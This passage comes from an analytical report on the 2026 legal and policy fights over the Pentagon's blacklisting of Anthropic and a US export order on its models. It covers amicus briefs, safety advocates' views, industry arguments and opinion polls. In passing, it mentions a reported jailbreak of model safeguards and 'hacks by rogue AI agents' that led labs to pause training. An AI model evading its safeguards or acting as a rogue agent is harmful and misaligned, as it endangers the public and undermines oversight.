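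EFF was blunter, even as it celebrated the August ruling. It wrote that Congress had left Americans "reliant on the whims of private companies", and that it did not want the military and an AI company to decide people's exposure to surveillance in closed-door negotiations. Scott (2026), surveillance director at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another advocacy group, also called on Congress to act. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* urged lawmakers to close the data-purchase loophole before renewing the foreign-intelligence programme.

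The civil-liberties groups and the Pentagon's defenders agree more on this point than their court filings suggest, since both want Congress to write the rules. They disagree about what suppliers may do until then. AFPI argues that a supplier has no right to fill a gap in the law, while EFF argues that companies must be free to step in without facing retribution. EFF's argument is stronger, at least while the Pentagon has several suppliers, because one company's refusal then hardly hinders it. But that also means a single refusal gives the public little protection.

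Four rights groups, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, filed a brief supporting neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). They argued that the Pentagon's use of Claude is already illegal because it leaves people too little time to judge whether a target is lawful. They accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes", including through American strikes on Iran. Their objection applies even when a human approves each strike, so Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare does not address it.

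### Notice and a chance to answer

The 149 former judges, appointed by presidents and governors of both parties, focused more on how the Pentagon had reached its decision than on what Anthropic had said. They argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief. Judges owe the executive deference on security matters, but the group says this covers judgements about facts, not the meaning of a statute (MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026)). On this reasoning, a court should take seriously Hegseth's view of how much damage a compromised model could do, but decide for itself whether a quarrel over contract terms fits Congress's definition of a supply-chain risk. The former judges thought it did not, and added that the Pentagon had "violated the necessary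 procedures".

The Foundation for American Innovation's brief sets out what Section 4713 requires before an agency excludes a supplier. Officials must consult and make a recommendation, give the company notice and a chance to respond, record specified findings in writing, and notify Congress. According to Gibson Dunn and MLex, the former judges' argument relies on statutes like this one. Anthropic itself made the constitutional argument, under the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, and the California court accepted it.

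A hearing might have changed the decision, or at least the reasoning behind it. Officials feared that the company might alter Claude during an operation. If they had raised this with the company before acting, they could have learned that it cannot access a deployed model.

Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. The usual argument for delay is that advance notice gives a saboteur time to strike. But Hegseth had already warned Anthropic, at the meeting of 24 February, that he would designate it three days later. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said nothing at that meeting about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise. Anthropic therefore had time to do harm if it had wanted to, but had not been told of any accusation of sabotage that it could answer. The government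 later reconsidered the designation. Clearinghouse lists a letter of 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect, in which Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the decision.

### Responses to the export order

Two members of the free-speech coalition, EFF and Cato, also criticised the export order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. EFF's 18 June response, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. EFF, which had defended a developer's right to refuse a customer in the Pentagon dispute, now argued that freedom of expression requires public access to the best AI tools, and that taking them away threatens people's rights without making anyone safer. It compared the order with the export controls on encryption software that it had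 fought in the 1990s.

The comparison is only partly apt, because the encryption cases concerned people who wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic keeps its models on its own computers and sells access to them. Export rules make an exception for widely disseminated software, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says reflects First Amendment values. The essay calls it "plausible" that Anthropic could use that exception. It also expresses doubt that giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

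Cato objected to the order as an arbitrary use of power. The day after Anthropic announced it, Frazier's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) criticised the government for singling out one company's models. The order's secrecy adds to that complaint. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government had not published the order's text, reasons or legal basis. Outsiders therefore could not tell why Anthropic's models needed a licence when its rivals' models did not.

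Secrecy also makes retaliation harder to prove. The coalition could quote Trump, Hegseth and Michael on their reasons for the February measures, but critics of the June order had to infer a motive from its timing and the earlier dispute. Anthropic said the government had cited a reported jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on its models, which would be a security reason if the danger was real.

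## AI safety advocates and researchers: for regulation, divided over these bans

Many people who work on AI safety want governments to have the power to stop a dangerous model. In June 2026 the United States stopped a model from a company known for its safety work, two days after the company's chief executive had asked for a power to block unsafe releases. The export order divided safety advocates over whether a badly run halt is better than none. The Pentagon dispute was simpler for them, because the government had punished a developer for restricting the use of its model, and those who commented on the designation mostly sided with Anthropic.

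### Developers' freedom to keep safety limits

Hours after Anthropic sued on 9 March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief supporting it. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of them. The OpenAI employees appeared to be acting against their employer's interest, since OpenAI had a new deal with the Pentagon.

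The employees argued mainly that the law has gaps: no comprehensive federal statute governs how military and intelligence agencies use AI inside the United States, and no enforceable standard determines when an autonomous weapon may choose and attack a target. "In the absence of public law", they wrote, the restrictions that developers impose on AI systems are "a vital safeguard against their catastrophic misuse". A blogger who reproduced the passage in *Legal Brief by OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (2026) agreed with the Pentagon's defenders that the remedy is to write the missing law. But the employees defended the restrictions only as a stopgap, so their argument would be much weaker once Congress passed enforceable rules.

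One signatory, Irpan (2026), gave more personal reasons in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. Irpan does not want fully autonomous weapons to exist at all, a stricter position than Anthropic's, but he makes an exception for a missile already in the air when the only alternative to shooting it down autonomously is to react too late. This is close to the hypersonic attack scenario Emil Michael put to Amodei, so Irpan and the Pentagon seem to agree about the example that caused so much anger, even if they disagree about who should write the exception. Like Anthropic's other supporters, he objected to the designation, which he called "exceptionally retributive", and not to the loss of the contract.

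Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours AI regulation, was more worried about the effect on other developers. In the statement published by Rocco, Morgan Plummer objected to the government using its powers "to punish American companies for building safeguards into their technology". Such punishment would give developers a reason to build fewer safeguards.

OpenAI's deal suggests that not every developer drew that lesson. But Nolan reported that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal, saying that the lines around these uses "deserved more deliberation than they got".

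### Stopping power, but under law

After the export order, several researchers accepted that the government should be able to stop a model but criticised how it had done so. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, published the following week, that "things feel very ad hoc". He added that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". On that view, withdrawing one company's model achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous capability from a competitor.

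Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that authority over AI should lie with government, despite its current "capabilities". Leahy compared regulators to referees, who must be separate from the players. The comparison supports the government's right to intervene but also counts against the June order, because referees normally enforce rules that players can read before the match.

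Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, would not give either side full control. She wants a technically capable agency to examine what companies are building and how they test it, backed by outside audits and legal liability. She pointed to state laws in New York, California and Illinois as a first step.

Toner also doubts that a model's public release is the right moment for the main safety check. Companies want to launch quickly, so a test required before release will probably be rushed. A model can also do harm before release if staff misuse it or an adversary steals it. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. This would give the government more power than it used in June, when it intervened only after Fable 5 had gone on sale.

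ARI, which had defended Anthropic in March, similarly argued that officials should not make such decisions "impulsively" or out of "political favouritism", according to The Star's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. In the same report, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a technology think tank, said a functioning administration would simply have asked for more tests or safeguards before release. Officials had an opportunity to do so, since Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

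To remedy the order's secrecy, Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. But earlier in June, officials had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

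### Amodei's aviation model

Anthropic itself made the fullest proposal for giving government the legal power to stop AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He now considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown what AI could do to cybersecurity.

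Under Amodei's plan, qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act on four violations:

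- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

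Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan that would not let an evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's plan is stronger on this point, but its framework is more tentative than Amodei's essay. The framework firmly recommends testing, disclosure and penalties for false statements, but it lists the power to block releases under "possible approaches" and says policymakers could start with something lighter. It also acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

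Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The revenue and research-spending thresholds partly address the first charge, because they would exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget. But a growing rival would still have to meet rules that Anthropic had helped design.

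After the export order, critics made a different accusation, that Anthropic wanted government control only on its own terms. One post mocked the company for begging for regulation, getting export controls and then protesting "NOT LIKE THIS!" Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted it and replied that people who complain that their house is cold may still object when someone burns it down. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, answered that there are many ways to regulate and that the administration had picked a very bad one.

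Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company's best defence is that Amodei had asked in his essay for protection against arbitrary decisions before the government made one that affected Anthropic.

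The critics still have a point about the terms themselves. Anthropic suggests several safeguards against government overreach, and the strictest combination would probably have prevented the June order even if the danger was real. Under that combination, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk and would have to go to court over one of the four violations, which do not include a partner's report of a jailbreak. Officials would first have needed an evaluator to find a significant risk of catastrophe, or evidence that the original evaluation was inadequate. Anthropic does allow for temporary restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, and it presents the safeguards as options for lawmakers to combine. A legislature that expects dangerous flaws to be discovered after release would have good reason to leave the agency more discretion.

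### The June order as a precedent

Some of the people most worried about AI saw something useful in the order. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said people had insisted that the government would never hinder AI, but the directive "came out of nowhere, and a ban on superintelligence could too" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans). He thought the hard part would be getting world leaders informed enough to act sensibly and in time.

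Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, was more enthusiastic. As Mowshowitz paraphrased him, Shapira wanted this kind of action so much that he welcomed the precedent, even though its execution was spiteful and "extremely stupid". Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that people should expect a bad intervention to have bad results unless they have a specific reason not to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, would not take a side so soon and asked people to stop assuming that he was celebrating. He said that an international treaty to stop all further AI escalation would clearly be good, but that smaller measures were "complicated". He liked that the order undermined the belief that no government would dare tell AI companies what to do, and that it might scare off investment in ever-larger models. He disliked that it was selective and likely to be overruled.

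The Center for AI Safety predicted that a government willing to block models with cyberattack capabilities could also forbid other hazardous activities, such as fully automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors without human researchers. It thought such action particularly likely if public support for regulation stayed strong.

The order is good evidence that Washington can interrupt the sale of a model at short notice and is willing to accept the cost to business. It is weaker evidence that the halt Soares and Yudkowsky want is feasible. Anthropic restored access after about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and the order limited who could use two finished models without forbidding Anthropic to train new ones. It did bar the company's foreign employees from using the two models, and Ball remarked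 that this plausibly made it, by accident, the first regulation of AI systems that improve themselves. A lasting halt would have to cover training as well as sales, and would need the cooperation of other countries.

The order may even have made that cooperation harder. Mowshowitz described it as cutting everyone else loose and preparing to race, the opposite of coordinating for safety. He also worried that developers would now have a reason to play down or hide what their models can do. That would be a serious loss for safety advocates, because much of what outsiders know about dangerous capabilities comes from developers' own reports.

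### Warnings as an invitation to take control

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He said the company had "widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon" and had asked for regulation, so it could not then dismiss a flaw in the model's guardrails as minor. Sacks is not a safety advocate, and The Star counted him among the Trump supporters who had strongly opposed AI regulation until a few weeks earlier.

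The Center for AI Safety made a milder version of this argument. It pointed out that Anthropic considered Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's strict safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. It argued that if users could easily get around Fable's safeguards, Fable would pose a foreseeable risk, large enough that it could prompt government intervention in any other technology. Anthropic disputes that the safeguards are easy to get around. It says the reported jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

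Amodei makes the point more strongly than Sacks does. He wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and may then need more aggressive regulation than he was proposing. States don't let private companies decide who may have such materials. Officials who believe this forecast have reason to take control early, and may not wait for Congress to design an agency.

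This is a convincing prediction of how governments behave, but a poor reason to blame Anthropic for the order. The company would have avoided the accusation if it had said less about what its model could do, but the government and the public would have been worse informed. Amodei rejects the idea that the industry's problem is poor marketing and considers it his duty to be open about the risks.

Adam Thierer, who disagrees with Mowshowitz about AI policy, understood why people wanted to see Anthropic punished. The company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", he wrote. But he thought people should judge the order on its merits, and by that standard he found it "truly outrageous".

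### Can one support mandatory pauses and oppose these bans?

Supporting mandatory pauses is consistent with opposing the Pentagon's designation, because pauses and usage restrictions both limit AI, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a limit. Opposing the export order is harder to reconcile with support for pauses. For about two weeks, the order did much of what supporters of a government power to stop AI had asked for, so advocates who reject it need to explain what it lacked.

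One issue is the lack of clear criteria for a ban. Anthropic says that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If that is right, banning models for any jailbreak would take every model off the market. Limiting bans to serious jailbreaks would require a definition of "serious", which the government did not publish. Sacks said the administration would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem, but Mowshowitz could not tell whether that meant fixing one particular jailbreak, which should be easy, or preventing all others like it, which he considered impossible.

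Officials could show the jailbreak method to the developer and an independent evaluator in confidence, and publish only their conclusion about how serious it is. Demanding that the government publish all its evidence would be unreasonable, because a working jailbreak is dangerous information. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern.

A right of appeal need not delay an urgent order. Under one of Anthropic's suggestions, a restriction could take effect immediately and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A supporter of pauses can accept this because it lets the government act before a court rules.

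According to Anthropic, other publicly available models could find the same vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. If so, equal treatment required the government either to leave Fable alone or to restrict those models too. Anyone who objects only because the government singled out Anthropic has to accept the wider ban if the danger is real.

Equal treatment is especially important for a pause, because a halt that binds only one company lets its rivals catch up. Anthropic had made this argument on 4 June. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as urging a global pause. The Center for AI Safety reported, more cautiously, that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause but would not stop alone, in case the least cautious developers caught up. The argument has limits, because by early September, after a series of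 hacks by rogue AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training, in what Fortune (2026) described as a competition to look more safety-conscious without losing customers.

These conditions do not reconcile every view. A person who thinks the danger is great enough for the state to act on suspicion alone has little reason to reject the June order, and Shapira did not reject it. Someone who demands proof of harm before any intervention cannot easily support a pause, which is meant to prevent harm before it is certain. But it is reasonable to require more proof for an order that names one company than for a rule that applies to all, because limiting how fast every developer may train larger models involves no accusation that any of them is selling a dangerous product. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help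 build the means for a general slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

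## Industry and innovation-policy groups

The technology industry's trade associations opposed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic without taking a side on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They worried about predictability, arguing that if a dispute over contract terms can put an American company on a security blacklist, other companies will hesitate to sell to the government and the armed forces will end up with worse technology. Think tanks that favour fast growth and a hard line on China also opposed the designation, for partly different reasons. Individual companies were less united. Several of Anthropic's rivals took on more Pentagon work, and the founder of one weapons maker wanted harsher treatment of Anthropic.

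### What the trade associations asked for

Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, on the morning of 4 March, that Silicon Valley's biggest players were staying silent. The same day, four trade associations wrote to Trump: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance. A fifth, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), wrote to Hegseth. ITI's members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

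Both letters were polite, and neither named Anthropic. In TechNet's *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026), the four groups asked Trump to reconsider the designation and use ordinary procurement procedures, then praised his AI policies. They said they were concerned about the precedent for the whole sector, not any one company. They also argued that America's advantage over China lies in having several competing suppliers, which keeps the military from depending on a single one. This argument partly helps the Pentagon's case, since Anthropic had until recently been the only supplier in its classified cloud, and the dispute pushed the Pentagon to bring in others.

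ITI warned Hegseth in a letter that the move could cause the government to lose its access to "best-in-class products and services". *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (Freifeld, 2026) called the letter the first significant support Anthropic had seen from the industry. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, was blunter, saying that companies need clear process and certainty and that "construing procurement law as a sanction mechanism" provides neither (CCIA, 2026).

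TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI then supported Anthropic in court. In CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), filed in California on 13 March, they wrote that blacklisting a company on a security pretext makes procurement "contingent on political favor rather than the rule of law". They said they had urged the Pentagon to take its concerns to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that Congress created in 2018 to assess supply-chain threats. The process had so far led to only three exclusion orders, all against the data-protection firm Acronis and an affiliate.

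### How one penalty could lead to worse technology

The four associations made their argument in most detail in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which they filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April. The brief begins with how the government buys technology. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, because developing their own takes longer and costs more. Vendors normally sell these products on their standard commercial terms, and the government adds little beyond the clauses the law requires, so a vendor's restrictions are a routine part of the sale.

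Selling to the military also takes investment up front. Anthropic obtained the government's highest security certification for unclassified cloud services, a top-secret facility clearance, and personal clearances for engineers who worked inside classified programmes. Companies make these investments expecting any dispute to follow known rules. They might lose a contract or face debarment, but the regulations forbid agencies from using debarment as punishment.

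The designation added a penalty that no company can estimate in advance. It came within days of failed negotiations, applied to all Pentagon procurement, and affected Anthropic's dealings with other contractors. The associations wrote that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk. Microsoft (2026) concluded in its own brief that if companies turn down government work, the government loses access to the best technology. Neither brief discusses prices at length, but a supplier that stays would have good reason to charge more for the added risk.

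Microsoft also explained how the risk spreads to a supplier's partners. Large software products combine components and services from many firms. If the Pentagon can suddenly make one component unusable, a company choosing a partner has to consider whether that partner might fall out with the government.

The weakest part of this argument is the prediction that companies will leave. A harsh penalty can also lead suppliers to accept the customer's terms, which the Pentagon would count as a success, and the expansion of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's military work fits that outcome better. Companies that earn most of their money elsewhere are more likely to withdraw, because a security label would put their main business at risk for the sake of a minor customer.

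The associations have better evidence for compliance costs, which their members were already paying. Under the regulations implementing section 4713, the ban covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, so contractors had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract". Programmers use Claude to write code that goes into other products, and companies often cannot tell afterwards which code it helped write. Some contractors also use it to check that their products meet the government's security standards.

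The Pentagon's order gave contractors 180 days to certify compliance. But the associations said contracting officers wanted contractors to start the work within days or weeks, and that replacing Claude would in some cases take at least six months. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The confusion lasted into July, when Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reported that even offices within the same agency were sending contractors materially different certification demands.

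These costs are a good argument for clearer instructions and a longer transition, but a weaker one against the designation itself, because any deeply embedded product is expensive to remove, even one that contains malicious code.

### A wider meaning of "supply-chain risk"

The industry had a broader complaint about the D.C. Circuit's September ruling. In CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2 October 2026), Burke Kappler of the association's litigation centre objected to the majority's reading of section 4713. The statute covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic had argued that this list describes hostile acts and so excludes suppliers without ill intent.

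The majority disagreed, holding that to "manipulate" something can simply mean to operate or control it skilfully, and that to "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier's motives do not matter, and a developer that openly forbids a use and is able to enforce the ban can fall under the same definition as a spy who plants a backdoor.

Kappler argued that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. He quoted the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor "not only a risk but a certainty" if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Commercial software licences contain many restrictions, such as limits on copying or the number of users. If the ruling stands, companies cannot rely on good faith to keep such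 terms outside the statute, and much depends on whether the Pentagon considers them reasonable.

A practical argument for the majority's reading is that soldiers face the same danger when a tool stops working during an operation, whether the cause is a licence or a foreign agent. But they can read a licence beforehand and plan around it, unlike a hidden flaw, so Kappler's objection is strongest for restrictions that a supplier has disclosed.

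### The pro-growth case

The Foundation for American Innovation wrote its brief with allies who are unlikely to be seen as opponents of military power. According to Clearinghouse, they included the Institute for Progress, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the newsletter ChinaTalk and Saif Khan, who has worked on chip export controls. Michael Sobolik, who writes about American strategy towards China, joined for the April version.

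These signatories want the Pentagon to have strong powers over its supply chain, and their brief asked the D.C. Circuit to rule "in a way that preserves lawful Pentagon power". They fear that careless use will discredit those powers. They especially emphasize one of the statute's required findings, that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In their view, Congress included it to make officials manage risk in a disciplined way rather than resort first to exclusion. If the judges needed more information, the signatories proposed that they order the Pentagon to produce the documents from the time of its decision, under seal if necessary.

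A civil-liberties group would find that remedy inadequate, because better paperwork would not cure the retaliation that the Cato Institute and the rest of the free-speech coalition alleged. The foundation and its allies said the court needed to decide only whether the order rested on the grounds and procedures that Congress requires. They would have had little left to object to if Hegseth had documented a real technical risk and shown that milder measures would fail. The coalition could still have cited what he wrote about Anthropic's "ideological whims" as evidence of retaliation.

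A judge can accept the narrower, procedural argument without deciding whether a model's values are speech or what motivated a cabinet secretary. But the argument gives a company less protection, because an agency that loses on procedure can often gather the missing evidence, make the required findings and issue the same order again.

The other part of the hawkish case is competition with China. Ball noted that the United States had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply-chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations called this a "perverse irony", because the ban made American AI riskier for defence contractors to use while Chinese developers offered many of the same capabilities at a fraction of the price. The government has other ways to keep Chinese models out of military systems, so the missing label is weak evidence that it trusts them more, though the comparison is effective in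 debate. People in national security, business and technology who shared these concerns wrote to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees on 5 March, in a letter the foundation published as *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026).

Some briefs combined both kinds of argument. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, told the D.C. Circuit that the government had violated the First Amendment and threatened the free market at taxpayers' expense, according to its law firm, BCLP (2026).

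### Rivals, partners and investors

OpenAI belonged to one of the associations that defended Anthropic, but it also gained from the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause, the government made a deal to use OpenAI's tools in classified missions. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" covered every Pentagon AI contract, so the rivals that expanded their military work presumably accepted broader terms than Anthropic would. OpenAI, however, says it secured the safety terms Anthropic wanted.

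Microsoft had the most obvious reason to object, because it builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon. The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed a brief asking only for a temporary order pausing the designation for existing contracts. It argued mainly from cost, disruption and the public interest, and made no free-speech argument. It pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, while the designation took effect immediately for contractors. It also cited OpenAI's new agreement as a sign that Anthropic and the Pentagon could still settle.

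Microsoft did take a position on the underlying dispute, writing that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control, and that it believed the government respected this position. The second limit is looser than Anthropic's, since it would allow a weapon to choose its own targets in a war that humans had started.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, backed the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and would have reacted even more forcefully himself, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that he accepts the government's decisions about whom he can sell to. He argued that any other position moves towards "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy".

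His argument works well for a company that wants to sell missiles to a country Washington distrusts. Anthropic's case was different. It was willing to sell to its own government, but not on every term the government demanded, and a state's power to forbid a sale does not obviously include the power to punish a company for refusing to make one.

Anthropic's investors mostly wanted the dispute to end. Lightspeed, Iconiq and Amazon urged the company to defuse it, according to the newsletter StrictlyVC. Albergotti reported that Anthropic came up when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth. But Mathews (2026) found in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that the investors did not all agree. A separate group of "values-led" investors joined the Freedom Economy Business Association in a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Chambers, a legal directory.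 Defence contractors and start-ups were rushing to replace Claude.

### Principle or self-interest

The main objection to the industry's case is that technology companies oppose most restrictions on their business and call it a defence of innovation. Critics can find support for this in the associations' record. TechNet and CCIA warned that a copyright class action against Anthropic would "chill investment in American AI companies", much as they warned that the designation would chill innovation. Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations* reports that CCIA also joined other lobbies in urging Washington to "assertively engage foreign governments" to deter AI rules that would weaken American leadership. If the associations predict damage to innovation from so many measures, their prediction about the designation deserves less weight without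 independent evidence.

The associations replied that they wanted the government to follow procedures that Congress had already written, not freedom from rules. They told the California court that they were not defending Anthropic's contract positions, and that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes on whatever terms it prefers. Some of their members had something to lose by helping Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google compete with it for the same contracts. Others, including Amazon and Nvidia, had invested in it. Self-interest therefore does not fully explain the associations' position, and the procedural complaint can be checked against the statute regardless of who makes it.

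In September, Anthropic left ITI, one of these allies, over three bills on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). ITI had asked Congress to drop the bills, saying they would hurt American dominance in global markets, while Anthropic supported all three. One bill would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chip exports to adversarial nations, and another would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. Anthropic's position is consistent, because a company can accept export controls that Congress enacts for a whole industry and still object to a penalty aimed at itself. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the bills, which would make it harder for its Chinese competitors to obtain the best hardware.

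## What surveys and court filings show about public and expert opinion

In most polls from February and March 2026, more Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon. In June, when the government restricted two of the company's models on security grounds, more people trusted the government than the company. Neither result is firm, because 56% of respondents in February had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute, and 56% in June said they did not know enough about the export dispute to have an opinion. Almost all the specialists who filed amicus briefs backed Anthropic, but they chose whether to take part, so the briefs are a poor guide to what experts in general think.

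### Five polls on the Pentagon dispute

The earliest poll is *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which the polling company Morning Consult conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank. Morning Consult also ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation and had already defended Anthropic. Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, paid for *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Change Research, a polling firm, names no outside sponsor for its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Robbins (2026) reported a poll by Team Lewis, a marketing agency, in an article advising defence-technology companies.

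| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Is penalising Anthropic government overreach, or necessary for national security? | 47% overreach, 29% necessary |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if an AI company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | 41% negotiate limits, 16% ban the company from doing business in the US, 12% require it to allow the uses, 31% not sure |
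| Demand Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic, or with Hegseth and the Pentagon? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure |
| Robbins | March, 1,000 US respondents | Do you approve of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | 48% approve, 24% disapprove, 28% unsure |

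Morning Consult polled adults for ITIF two days before Trump and Hegseth acted, so respondents were judging a threatened penalty. Among those who knew of the dispute, 50% called a penalty overreach and 35% called it necessary. That 15-point gap was slightly smaller than the 18-point gap among all adults, which gives little support to the idea that people would turn against the government if they learned more. Only 12% of the whole sample had heard "a lot" about the dispute.

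Republicans who knew about the dispute were still divided, with 44% saying a penalty was necessary and 39% calling it overreach. Among Democrats who knew about it, 57% called it overreach.

The parties disagreed more sharply over whether the government should force an AI company to comply. The day before the poll, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. ITIF reported that 45% of adults opposed using emergency laws to make an AI company comply and 35% supported it. Republicans supported it by 54% to 29%, and Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%. Yet 65% of Republicans said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants something different, so at least 19% of Republicans gave both answers. Some may have meant that a company should set limits until the government overrules it, but it seems just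 as likely that they had not thought much about whether the two answers were consistent.

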